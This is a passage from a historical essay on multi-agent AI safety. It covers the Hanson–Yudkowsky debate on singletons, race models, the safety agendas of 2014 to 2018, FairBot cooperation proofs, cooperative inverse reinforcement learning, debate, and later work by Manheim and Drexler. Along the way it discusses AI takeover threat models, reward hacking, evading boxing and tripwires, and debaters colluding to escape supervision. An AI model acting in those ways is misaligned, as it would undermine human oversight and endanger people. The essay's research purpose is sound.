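A mistake in those goals might be permanent. Bostrom pointed out in his essay on singletons that when one state adopts ruinous policies, its people can emigrate and other states can overtake it, invade it or set a better example. None of these remedies is possible under a singleton, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. He still thought a singleton would probably form eventually. For anyone who accepted all six steps, the urgent task was to get one agent's goals right before it became powerful.

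### Hanson's case for gradual and shared progress

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agreed that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people. He mainly objected to the claim that the explosion would be local. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

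Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever had such a head start, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

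Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains. Neither did farming or industry, which Hanson had used to estimate how much growth might speed up after the next big innovation. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could redesign its own thinking would differ from all of these, so past growth rates were a poor guide.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap widens when a few design choices are crucial or when each win adds to the winner's advantage. It narrows when information leaks, or when competitors share standards or depend on one another's products. He observed that the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, while the gains from farming and industry were spread much less unequally, mainly because information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky accepted all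 of these factors and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He and Hanson disagreed about which factors would matter most for AI.

Hanson also worried about the effects of the argument itself. If developers believe that the winner takes everything, they will refuse to share or cooperate, and their belief will help to make itself true. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on the technology:

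- If progress is smooth, nobody gets far ahead even when developers keep their work secret.
- If progress is steeper, a leader can dominate when developers keep secrets but not when they share.
- If progress has cliffs, one new discovery can let its owner take over even though everyone had shared everything until then.

Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. Expectations could decide the outcome only in the steep case. Hanson replied that AI would then differ from every earlier technology, and that he had not heard a good enough argument for so large a difference. James Miller, who also contributed to the debate, suggested that both could be right about different periods. Hanson was mostly discussing the years after the first brain emulations (software copies of human brains), while Yudkowsky was discussing the arrival of minds that could rapidly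 improve themselves.

When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Hanson complained on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom had hardly mentioned the issue in 300 pages. He said again that he found it hard to accept that one machine, built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go within weeks from losing to a single human to easily taking over the world. He expected growth to be faster and uneven, but not that uneven. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had already listed as a research question whether an intelligence explosion would occur within one project or across the whole economy.

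Other critics attacked the idea of self-improvement. In 2013, a writer on Econlib, an economics site, agreed with Hanson that progress would be gradual and decentralized, but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all, arguing that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post expected a successful AI to have short code and a vast number of learned connections, which would make up most of its mind and which even the AI could not easily understand or rewrite. This fairly describes today's language models. But the commenter conceded that an AI might still build a better successor, which would be enough for Good's argument.

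None of this led to a rival programme of safety research. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson, the best-known advocate of the multipolar view, said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later. Those who expected one dominant AI thought the problem was urgent, and this difference may help explain why the multipolar view produced so little technical work at first.

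### Why many AIs did not seem safer

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both considered worlds with many powerful AIs, and saw them mainly as a reason to want a good singleton. In the debate, Yudkowsky called the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that parties able to attack one another would all spend heavily on defence. If nobody enforced property rights in space, colonizers would race to seize resources and use them up. And nobody could rescue minds that a sadist held captive in a distant star system. If AI did not improve fast enough for one project to take over, Yudkowsky's fallback was for brain emulations to set up a central authority controlled by majority vote.

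Bostrom had listed similar problems that a singleton could solve: arms races, a race to colonize space, extreme inequality after one group's technological breakthrough, and evolution toward outcomes that nobody wants. Both men cited Hanson's 1998 model of the race to colonize space, which provided one of the main arguments for a singleton even though Hanson opposed the idea.

The chapter on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence* is largely about economics. Bostrom compared workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs had made more useful before cars and tractors replaced them. Cheap machine labour could push wages below what a person needs to live, though people who owned capital might become very rich. Digital minds could also copy themselves in minutes, so their number might grow until each earned only enough to cover its running costs, as human populations did for most of history.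 Competition would favour the most productive minds, whether or not they enjoyed their lives or were even conscious, and in the worst case Bostrom pictured a technologically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit.

He also doubted that such a world would stay multipolar. A later technological advance could still give one party a decisive lead. Many copies of one mind could share a goal and avoid the internal conflicts that limit human organizations, so a group of copies might outgrow its rivals. Or the powers might agree to a treaty and set up a common authority to enforce it.

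Bostrom did not show that any of these possible routes to a singleton was likely. His bleak economic picture also depends on weak rules, since a world that could limit copying or tax capital might avoid much of it. The reviewer of his book at Bayesian Investor Blog (2014) thought it more likely than Bostrom did that several independently designed AIs would form a "weakly coordinated singleton". Like a singleton formed by treaty, it would last only while its members kept their agreement, so its safety would depend on how they dealt with one another. Giving one agent the right goals would not be enough, even though the outcome counts as a singleton under Bostrom's definition.

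Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was influential. Miles Brundage noted in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it, and that Bostrom said his ideas had gained traction at major technology companies.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) brought many actors into the discussion by modeling a race between teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is small, skimping on safety does more than skill to help a team finish first.

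A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut brings a gain of εse/µ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

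s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero. Extra teams increase the risk because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for three levels of information give these risks:

| What each team knows | e | µ | Two teams | Five teams |
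|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but the fourth row is an exception. There, each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters a great deal, so only weak teams take risks. A weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

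Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, agreeing on common aims and encouraging teams to merge, which was advice for governments, funders and managers. Their model assumes that the first AI will be transformative, and it ends when one team finishes, so no two AIs ever interact. It represents safety as a single number that a team can raise or lower, without describing how. In this model, the number of developers was therefore a question of strategy, and the technical problem was still how to make one system safe.

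### The workshop of January 2015

On 26 January 2015, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, held a workshop with Hanson in Berkeley, California. Grace (2015) announced in *Event* that the workshop aimed to find promising research projects on multipolar scenarios. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* contains 31 of them.

Three of the projects come close to what researchers later called multi-agent safety. One was to identify risks distinctive to a multipolar scenario or much more serious in one. The examples were evolution toward an outcome nobody wanted at first, AIs that are poorly integrated into human society and destroy it or allow its destruction, and AIs with different values that end up with most of the resources.

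Another topic was how programs could make commitments to each other. People often fail to cooperate because neither side can prove that it will keep a promise. A program might do better by proving something about its own source code, so participants asked what proofs of this kind could become available and how they would change competition. A related project was to design programs whose only function is to enforce a deal between two parties.

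The third was to check whether general safety methods carry over to a world of many AIs. These methods included boxing, which confines an AI to limit its effects on the outside world, and tripwires, which shut it down at signs of danger. A box that contains one AI, for example, may not work if a second AI outside has reasons to help it. Such a check could have changed priorities early.

Most of the list covered other topics. Eleven projects were labeled "concrete", meaning they were more likely to have specific questions and feasible methods. Seven of those concerned how a multipolar world might come about, and they included surveys of experts and records of how suddenly software had improved in the past. The questions about distinctive risks and commitment did not have the label. AI Impacts also called the list an inclusive collection of suggestions and did not rank them.

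Grace (2015) announced the list in *Multipolar research questions* on 11 February, hoping it would inspire applicants for the Future of Life Institute's new grants. The workshop had produced good questions but had not given anyone the money or the responsibility to answer them. One project did reach a clear result. Hanson was already writing a book that predicted a world of brain emulations in detail, and he published it as *The Age of Em* in 2016. Commitment between AI systems became a research topic again in Clifton's 2020 agenda, but the similarity does not show that Clifton got it from the list.

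### The polarity problem

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later argued in a draft paper that multipolar outcomes are probably safer. They called the question of how likely one dominant AI is, given that at least one power-seeking AI exists, the polarity problem. To answer it, they compared three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AI is behind the first, the attack time is how long the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and the defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. The first AI wins if

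attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. With modest uncertainty about each number, one AI is almost certain to dominate. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, the probability that one AI dominates falls to about 0.3 percent. The time an AI needs to develop the ability to attack does not matter in this model, because it is the same for both AIs and cancels out. Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff does matter, since an accelerating leader gets further ahead. The two views differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that timing alone decides a conflict, whatever the difference in strength.

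In a more detailed version of the objection, each AI weighs its chances before acting. An AI that has many rivals, or does not know whether it is ahead, has more reason to defend itself than to attack. The singleton argument relies on one AI having a decisive lead, but that lead is less useful to an AI that cannot be sure it has one.

The argument that many AIs would be safer than one begins with a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI takes over, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may also be able to form alliances with others, as small states do.

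This depends on each AI turning out well or badly independently of the others. If each of ten independent AIs has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten come from the same methods and share the same flaw, the chance is still 10 percent. An aligned minority also needs enough power to protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become casualties in a long war between AIs, and that frequent wars might make a single AI the better gamble. Their model leaves out bargaining because they expect a leader could not be trusted to keep a deal, so the work on commitment that participants proposed in 2015 could change their conclusions.

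Their conclusion also conflicts with the race model's usual advice to reduce the number of teams. The two models cover different dangers. Having more teams may lead to more corner-cutting before the first powerful AI exists, but it also shortens the lag between the first and the second. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein were unsure that adding developers would help overall, because more developers would make it harder to agree not to build dangerous AIs and harder to detect and disable them.

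In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of comparable strength, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to one project pulling away from the rest. However, the singleton argument is mainly about a later time, when AI does most of the work of improving AI. A lag of a few months could be decisive then if an attack took only days. The present balance is evidence against an early local explosion, but it cannot show that the leading developers will stay evenly matched.

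## The accident in one system: what the agendas of 2014 to 2018 listed

Researchers who expected a single dominant AI needed to know how to build one system that does what people want. Between December 2014 and June 2016, three groups published lists of problems for others to work on. They disagreed about how far ahead to look, but all three mostly described one system and the people who build it.

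### One agent and its programmers

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, announced the earliest list on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, began by claiming that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default want resources that people are using. They doubted that it would share, since an artificial agent has no built-in sense of fairness. The task was to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, give it good goals, and make sure it helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

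They divided this task into six topics:

- **Realistic world models:** how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- **Decision theory:** what makes one available action better than another.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason well without having worked out everything that follows from the known facts.
- **Vingean reflection:** how an agent can trust a successor that is cleverer than itself.
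- **Error tolerance:** how to build an agent that does not resist correction or shutdown.
- **Value learning:** how an agent can learn what its operators want.

A second agent appears under decision theory, where an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. With the payoffs of the shared reserve, an agent using standard reasoning treats the copy's action as fixed and takes, so each side gets 1. But the copy must make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 for both or 1 for both. Soares and Fallenstein also asked about an opponent that matches the agent only 98 percent of the time. If the agent may count on that match, the expected payoff is 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 for restraint and (0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × 4) = 1.06 for taking. They did not know how to state a general rule for when an agent may count on the match.

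In a footnote, they accepted that this was a problem in game theory but called the label secondary. They wanted a procedure that finds the best action for an agent in any setting, and the second player was there to test how well one agent reasons. None of the six topics concerned the combined effect of many such agents on people.

### Verification, validity, security and control

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reached a much wider audience. Participants in a 2015 conference helped to draft it, and more than 8,000 people signed the open letter that it accompanied. It covered unemployment, law and autonomous weapons as well as computer science, where Russell and colleagues distinguished four kinds of research:

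- **Verification:** did I build the system right?
- **Validity:** did I build the right system?
- **Security:** how can I stop outsiders from manipulating it?
- **Control:** if I built it wrong, can I fix it?

These questions assume one builder and one system. Russell and colleagues described a typical verification result as showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. In such a proof, any other AI is part of the environment. Of the two agents that destroyed *paper.tex*, one deleted the original and the other wiped the copy on tape. Each could have come with a correct proof of safety that assumed nobody would do what the other agent did.

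Russell and colleagues warned that a proof about a system's behavior may rest on assumptions about its environment that are false in the real world. They also hoped that engineers could combine guarantees about components into guarantees about a whole system, but their example was a single agent built from modules.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" mentions interaction under several headings but does not list it as a research topic of its own. Under security, it notes that AI systems connected in networks will have to manage their trust intelligently, and it calls for research on establishing trust from behaviour and on computer models of reputation. Under validity, it raises the question of how a system should allow for correlations between its own behaviour and that of other agents. It also mentions the risk that autonomous weapons could start accidental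 wars, and it draws on older literature about agents by quoting Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning about unsafe ones.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is a longer list from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads. Its table of contents has separate entries for software, psychological and hardware containment, but it too has none for interacting AI systems.

### The cleaning robot

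Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that discussions of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative. They wanted problems that researchers could study in experiments on existing machine learning. The paper is about accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". More fully, an accident occurs when a designer has a task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

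| Problem | Origin | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a candy wrapper |
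| Unsafe exploration | The robot learns by trying things out | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the training environment | Use methods in an office that are safe only in a factory |

The case of the two firms that share a reserve of computing time does not fit this list. Each designer got the agent they wanted, one that maximizes its own firm's earnings. Neither objective has a loophole, and neither agent is still learning or in unfamiliar surroundings. Each firm earns 1 when it could have earned 3, even though neither system has had an accident. Each firm's loss could be called a side effect of the other firm's agent, but that agent's designer would have no reason to remove it.

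Miscoordination fits the definition better. If one company builds both agents to share a machine and both arrive in the morning, the system has failed at the task its designer had in mind. The definition can therefore cover a team of agents with one designer, but it is hard to apply to conflict between agents whose designers want different things.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems with real incidents. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. US investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture", because Uber's managers could check how its test drivers behaved but rarely did, although the crash looks like unsafe exploration by one system. Raji and Dobbe argued that such failures arise from a network of people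 and technology. They also described side effects as harm to other parties in a multi-agent system, where the company that builds the AI usually has the most power. Most of the agents in their cases are people and companies, so the paper is stronger evidence against blaming one machine than for a special danger from interacting AI systems.

### Other agents as a remedy

*Concrete Problems* does discuss other agents, but mostly as a way to make one system safer. Amodei and colleagues regarded side effects as a stand-in for what economists call negative externalities, or harms to others, because a change that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. Under the heading "Multi-Agent Approaches", they suggested that a robot should understand the interests of all the agents around it, including people, and avoid harming them. They also suggested training an agent to act so that an observer can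 easily infer its goal.

Amodei and colleagues made a similar proposal for reward hacking. An agent can search for loopholes in its reward function, but the function is static. If the reward function were an agent too, it could search for situations that the first agent rates highly but a person rates poorly. They noted that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a subtle sense, than the agent it checks. They did not discuss whether the two might collude.

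For oversight, Amodei and colleagues considered a top-level agent that divides its work among sub-agents and rewards them for completing each part. The top-level agent could then learn from rare human feedback while the sub-agents learned from frequent rewards. They added in a footnote that sub-agents might act against the top-level agent's real goals, much as that agent might act against a person's. This is the paper's clearest example of AI agents causing trouble for one another, but they called it an "intriguing analogy" and did not make it a sixth problem.

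"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) came close to describing a conflict between robots. It considered limiting a robot's side effects by penalizing any difference between the present state of the room and its initial state, but rejected this penalty because the robot would resist changes made by any other agent. Two such robots switched on at different times would have different initial states to restore, and might keep moving the same chair back and forth.

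### The grants of 2015

Some AI safety funding in 2015 went to work on interacting systems, so the field did not neglect interaction completely. In the first round of its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the Future of Life Institute awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, using donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Two grants of $200,000 each, together about 6 percent of the round, went to established multi-agent researchers for work on interacting systems.

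David Parkes of Harvard received his grant for "Mechanism Design for AI Architectures". In mechanism design, economists choose rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result. For example, a caller might choose the phone carrier with the lowest bid but pay it the second-lowest bid. In his project summary, Parkes foresaw a "massive number of AIs" owned and run by many different people and organizations. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher David Parkes*, describes the problem of how to reward each AI so that the whole system behaves well without a central manager making the final decisions.

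Changing the rewards can help, as the shared reserve shows. Suppose an agent that takes from it while the other restrains itself must pay 2 to the other firm.

| | B restrains | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A takes** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Restraint now earns each firm 1 more than no restraint, whatever the other firm does. Any payment above 1 makes restraint the more profitable choice. The agents are as selfish as before, but somebody has to collect the payment.

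Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan studied threats from AI to the financial system. According to *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016), algorithms already managed more than half the trading volume in US shares. Wellman worried that a trading agent might learn by itself to manipulate prices. For example, it could learn spoofing, which is placing bids it intends to cancel in order to move the price and profit from the false signal. His team reproduced spoofing in simulated markets to learn how to detect it and how to design markets that are less vulnerable to it. He hoped the lessons would also apply to much more advanced AI.

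Other grants also dealt partly with interaction. A project to build toy models of the alignment problem included work on "flexible cooperation in multi-agent settings". Another, led by Adrian Weller at Cambridge, looked at AI agents that police other AI agents, perhaps by setting traps for them. Michael Wooldridge, who had co-written the 1998 survey of agent research, and Daniel Weld also received grants. So several grantees knew the older field well. Parkes and Wellman both later co-wrote Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report on multi-agent risk.

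### Why the grants did not create a category

In this case, some of the funding came before the concern had become a problem class, the reverse of the order described at the start of this history. It paid for separate projects that had no common name.

The call for proposals helps to explain this. It suggested the same four headings for computer science as Russell and colleagues (verification, validity, security and control) and also listed topics in law, economics and education. Parkes, a specialist in interaction, had given feedback on Russell and colleagues' paper, but the call had no heading for his subject. Parkes described his project in the terms of economics, and Wellman used those of finance. The toy-model project used the terms of alignment, and nobody received a grant to explain what the projects had in common.

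The institute also offered larger grants to found research centres, but only for AI policy. One went to a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Multi-agent safety got no comparable centre, so when the individual grants ended, no organization had the job of continuing the work.

Results also came slowly. By September 2016, Kumar records, Parkes's project had published two papers, both on privacy in machine learning. Three more were still planned, including two on mechanisms for multi-agent AI. The institute had announced that later rounds would probably focus on the most successful areas, which favoured subjects with early results.

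Interaction also had a small place at meetings. In 2016, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks and workshops on safe AI. The workshop on "Agent Models and Multi-Agent Dilemmas" lasted one day, compared with two days each for those on transparency, robustness and preferences. The announcement for that workshop began with the design of a single agent and gave the example of a spam filter whose success leads spammers to change their messages.

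By contrast, *Concrete Problems* defined accidents in one system, named five problems and proposed experiments that a student could start on. The same grant round helped pay for it through a grant that supported Paul Christiano, one of its main authors. A similar document about interaction between systems might have brought Parkes, Wellman and the others together, but none appeared until 2020.

It is less clear why nobody wrote one sooner. Most learning agents of 2016 played video games or controlled simple robots, and a researcher could reasonably have thought that societies of capable agents were too far off to study. That does not explain the delay in finance, where trading programs were already affecting one another. The reviewers' deliberations were confidential, so the reasons given here are inferences from what the institute asked for and funded.

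### Cooperation by proof

In safety research, the most developed work on interaction began with a question about programs that can read each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz, who had helped develop the theory of social laws, defined program equilibrium in 2004. Each of two players chooses a program to play a game on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before acting. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player can do better by switching programs.

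Critch gives a simple example in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). A program called IsMeBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both firms that share the reserve use IsMeBot, both agents show restraint and each firm earns 3. If firm A switches to any other program, B's agent takes, and A earns at most 1. Neither firm gains by switching, so restraint is stable even in a game with one round and no outside enforcement. However, if someone adds a harmless comment to one copy, the two no longer match and both agents take.

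Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a way around this weakness at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. This seems circular when two FairBots meet, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. But they do cooperate, even if different people wrote them. The argument, which follows the one in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), concerns the statement P, "both programs restrain":

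1. Suppose a proof of P exists. Each program can then find a proof that the other will restrain, so each restrains, and P is true.
2. The system of logic that the programs use can reproduce this reasoning. It therefore proves the statement "if P is provable, then P is true."
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that any such system that proves this statement also proves P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both restrain.

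This is the main idea behind Löb's theorem, a surprising result. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true." Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof of L, so it can also prove that L is provable. From these two results, it can prove P. By step 2, P is then true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is what L states. The system has now proved L, so L is provable and P follows.

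FairBot is also hard to exploit. As long as its logic proves nothing false, it never restrains against a program that takes. If firm A replaces its FairBot with another program, B's FairBot restrains only if it proves that the new program will restrain too, in which case A gets 3. Otherwise B's FairBot takes, and A gets at most 1. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium, even if one has a stray comment in its code.

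The original FairBot can search through proofs without a time limit. Critch extended the result to programs with limited computing power, in a paper that the Future of Life Institute lists among the results of its grants. Each program must still have the other's true code and be able to prove things about it. Nobody can prove such things about a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. The method also produces bad cooperation as reliably as good cooperation. For example, if "restrain" means charging customers a high price, two FairBots will fix prices.

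This work reached multi-agent researchers. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a version of the FairBot paper appeared at a 2014 workshop on agents that interact without prior coordination. Safety researchers, though, treated the work as decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein valued it as a new approach to how one agent should reason about actions it does not take, and Russell and colleagues cited it under validity. Participants at the January 2015 AI Impacts workshop thought such proofs could also help AI systems make commitments to each other, but neither agenda made that a separate topic.

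### Two players, one safe system

Two other methods from this period used game theory to make a single system safe. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced one of them in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), with support from the 2015 grants. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what a person wants by watching what the person does. The cooperative version is a game between a person and a robot that receive the same reward. Only the person knows what earns the reward, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

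Suppose the cleaning robot finds an old box. It estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner wants the box gone, in which case throwing it away is worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the box matters to the owner, in which case throwing it away is worth −10. If the robot throws the box away without asking, the expected value is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2. If it leaves the box alone, the value is 0. If it announces its plan and lets the owner stop it, it will throw the box away only if the owner wants it gone, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that maximizes expected value will therefore let the owner stop it, even without an order to do so.

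This result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the owner's judgement. A robot that is sure it knows best gains nothing by asking. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking is worth 6 − 10q, so once q exceeds 40 percent the robot expects to do better by acting alone.

The game has only one person and one robot, with no conflict of interest between them. A robot that learned firm A's wishes perfectly would still take from the shared reserve.

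Debate, by contrast, makes the two players rivals. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI on questions too hard for them to answer alone. Two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person picks as the winner the agent that gave the more truthful and useful information. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, each gains by exposing the other's false claims. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that an honest agent usually wins.

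Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each image. When two debaters chose those pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. This showed that competition can bring out useful evidence, but only in a test where each question had a clear right answer and the judge had no human prejudices to exploit.

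The safety of a debate system also depends on its two agents remaining opponents. Within a single debate, they cannot both gain by colluding, because their scores always add up to the same total. But if they also have a goal outside the debate, such as avoiding closer supervision, both might gain by agreeing on a false answer.

The players' interests coincide in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and are completely opposed in debate. Agents working for different owners are usually in mixed-motive settings, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they do over the shared reserve.

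## Harm from the arrangement of systems and not from one faulty system

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and debate both added a second player to make one system safe. Between 2018 and 2021, several researchers argued that systems that are safe on their own can still be dangerous together. They gave different reasons, and each requires a different remedy.

### Several optimizers and one threshold

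Safety researchers already knew that a single system can fail when its designer cannot measure a goal directly and gives it a measurable substitute. The substitute stops matching the goal once the system optimizes it far enough. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, David Manheim (2018) argued that several systems can together push the world to the point where this mismatch appears, even when none could do so alone, and he called this accidental steering.

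One of his models has a catastrophic threshold T. Each agent i controls a quantity xᵢ and judges its success by xᵢ alone. What all the agents really want is G, where

G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T.

Suppose five agents have a = 0 and T = 10. If each sets its quantity to 2, the total is 10 and G is 10. If each then raises its quantity to 2.5, every agent records a 25 percent improvement, but the total rises to 12.5 and G falls to −12.5. The agents share a goal, and a quantity of 2.5 from any one agent alone would be harmless. They fail because none can see what the others are doing. Manheim's example was overfishing, in which each group watches its local stock until the fish population collapses across all regions.

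Even simple programs can fail this way. Manheim cited two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one program always charges 0.99 times its rival's price, and the rival charges 1.25 times the first program's price, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, so a $50 book costs about $18 million after 60 rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

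Manheim listed four other kinds of failure. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals waste resources competing, as scientists do when they spend time on grant applications instead of research. In the other three, an opponent may exploit gaps in a victim's picture of the world, feed it false or selected data, or take over the computer it runs on.

Manheim thought some failures of this kind were unavoidable, because an agent has to predict others who are also trying to predict it. Even without betting, two-player Texas Hold'em poker has about 2.8 trillion possible deals, and a third player raises the number more than a thousandfold. Every agent must therefore simplify, and any simplification will be wrong in some cases. The resulting errors may not be serious, and Manheim conceded that the failures seen so far had been minor. He also accepted that a singleton was the more important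 source of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

His definition counts an interaction as a failure only if an agent makes its own outcome worse, so it leaves out price-fixing.

### General intelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that studies of superintelligence usually pictured a mind pursuing its own goals, an idea borrowed from idealized models of human decision makers. He proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and at the tasks those systems perform.

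Drexler set out the argument step by step in slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks. As developers automate those tasks, AI helps to produce better AI and a growing range of services that can eventually cover any task people want done. The ability to develop new services on demand is a form of general intelligence, though no single system has it. Drexler expected recursive improvement to happen across an industry, rather than inside one mind as Yudkowsky had expected.

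Drexler thought this arrangement offered more opportunities for safety than one general agent would, since people could inspect and limit each service. His contribution was to make the arrangement the object of study instead of a single mind. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Another critic pointed out that an agent told simply to make money, with little supervision, would be very valuable to its owner even if services could do all the productive work. People would therefore still have a reason to build such agents.

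Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not foreseen. The fit is partial, since companies now sell general models that also work as agents. The report may have had less influence than its ideas deserved. One reader who admired Critch's later work thought Drexler's report already contained the same insight but was so hard to read that no one cared.

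### Structure beside accident and misuse

By 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually divided risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. A regulator who considers only that step will try to improve the engineer's work or stop the criminal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed also studying how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology, which they called a structural perspective.

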